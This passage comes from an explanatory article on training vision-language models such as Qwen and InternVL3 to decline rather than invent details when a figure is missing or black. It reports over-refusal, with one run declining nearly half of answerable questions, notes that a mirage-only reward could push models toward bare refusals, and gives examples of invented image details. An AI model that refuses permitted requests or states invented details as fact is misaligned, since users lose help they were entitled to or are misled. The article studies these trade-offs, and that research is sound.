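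None of these experiments tested a prompt with no image at all. A black image still reaches the model as visual tokens, which the model can learn to associate with declining, but a caption-only prompt contains no such tokens. After training on wrong pictures alone, the model still produced mirages for 22% of black images, so training on one kind of bad input only partly carries over to another. It is an open question whether a model trained on black images would also decline when Fig. 3 is absent, though adding examples with missing images to the training would be easy.

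### The cost of declining too often

The price of the training is false abstention. Across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed, the model declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25.0% of the right pictures. The runs with the fewest mirages declined most often. The same trade-off was sharper in InternVL3-8B, another open model:

| InternVL3-8B | Mirages | Declined with the right picture | Accuracy |
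|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 13.5% | 6.2% | 49.6% |
| Second training run | 2.9% | 44.3% | 35.9% |

The second run did very well at avoiding mirages, but the model refused nearly half of the questions it should have tried to answer.

Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first token of a refusal slightly less likely. In one Qwen run, this reduced false abstention from 29% to 10% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10%.

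The best balance between mirages and unnecessary refusals depends on how often pictures are missing. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests arrive with a black image and the average Qwen results apply. The training prevents about seven mirages but causes about 121 extra refusals of requests that came with the right picture. This is worthwhile only if a mirage does more than 16 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. A mirage may do that much harm when the picture is an X-ray, but it probably doesn't for most photographs of lime kilns. If more than about 14% of the images were black, the training would prevent more mirages than it added refusals.

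Ahmed and colleagues also made this trade without training the model, by using SigLIP, the separate model that scores how well a picture matches a question, to reject doubtful pictures. This gave the same 6% mirage rate as training and slightly fewer false abstentions (26% compared with 29%). The trained model answered more questions correctly, at 45% compared with 38%, though both were below the original model's 55% without the filter.

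### Why this may not help text-only models

Much of this training has no direct equivalent for a text-only model. Such a model has no projector to train and can't receive a right, wrong or black picture, so it can't learn from the contrast between pictures, which was decisive for Qwen.

The lesson could carry over, because the second stage changes only the language part of the model. Ahmed and colleagues think the decision to answer or decline is made there, though they haven't shown this causally. The training also worked on Llama 3.2 Vision, reducing its mirage rate from 71% to 12%. That model still contains the unaltered text-only Llama 3.1, so researchers could add the newly trained weights to Llama 3.1 alone. If it then declined more often to describe Fig. 3, while still answering ordinary questions, the lesson would have carried over. If nothing changed, the vision model had probably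 learned to respond to visual tokens.

A more direct approach would replace the pictures with text. The training could use the same caption in several prompts that call for different replies:

| Prompt | Reply to reward |
|---|---|
| The caption and a written description of the figure, with the question "What does Fig. 3 show?" | An answer based on the description |
| The caption and the question, with no description | A statement that the figure is missing, with an explanation of the caption |
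| The caption, the question and a description of a different figure | A statement that the description doesn't match |
| The caption and a request to imagine the figure | An imagined description |

The results for Qwen suggest that every row needs its own examples. A model trained without examples of the first row might learn to decline whenever a prompt mentions a figure, even when the text contains all the information required to answer, and one trained without examples of the last row might refuse to help the novelist. No published experiment has tried this set of prompts.

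### Declining without refusing to help

TIDE teaches complete refusals such as "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." That makes sense for a question about an X-ray, where the rest of the prompt may contain nothing useful. A caption does contain something useful, so a bare refusal wastes it. A better reply to "What does Fig. 3 show?" might be:

> Fig. 3 did not come through, so I can't describe it. According to the caption, it shows the lime kiln at Skarrow Farm from the north-east, after the repairs of 1911. Kilns like this usually have an arched opening at the base, though the figure may not show it.

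A reward based only on whether the model produced a mirage would be the same for this reply and for "I can't see the figure", because neither is a mirage. Training with such a reward could easily teach the model to give the shorter reply.

A grader that scores each statement separately could distinguish invented details from honest statements. For example, it could give one point for saying that the image is missing and one for each fact from the caption, subtract three for each detail stated as fact that only the image could show, and give nothing for general knowledge or labelled guesses.

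| Reply | Points gained | Points lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original description, with the workmen | 3 for the kiln, the viewpoint and the repairs | 9 for the photograph, the paler masonry and the workmen | −6 |
| "I can't see the figure." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The longer reply above | 1 for the missing figure, and 3 for the kiln, the viewpoint and the repairs | 0 | 4 |

Labelled guesses score zero so that the model can't raise its total by adding dozens of them. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the penalty for an invented workman has to outweigh the points for a few facts copied from the caption. The grader also needs to see the user's request, since this scale would give a very low score to the imagined photograph that the novelist asked for.
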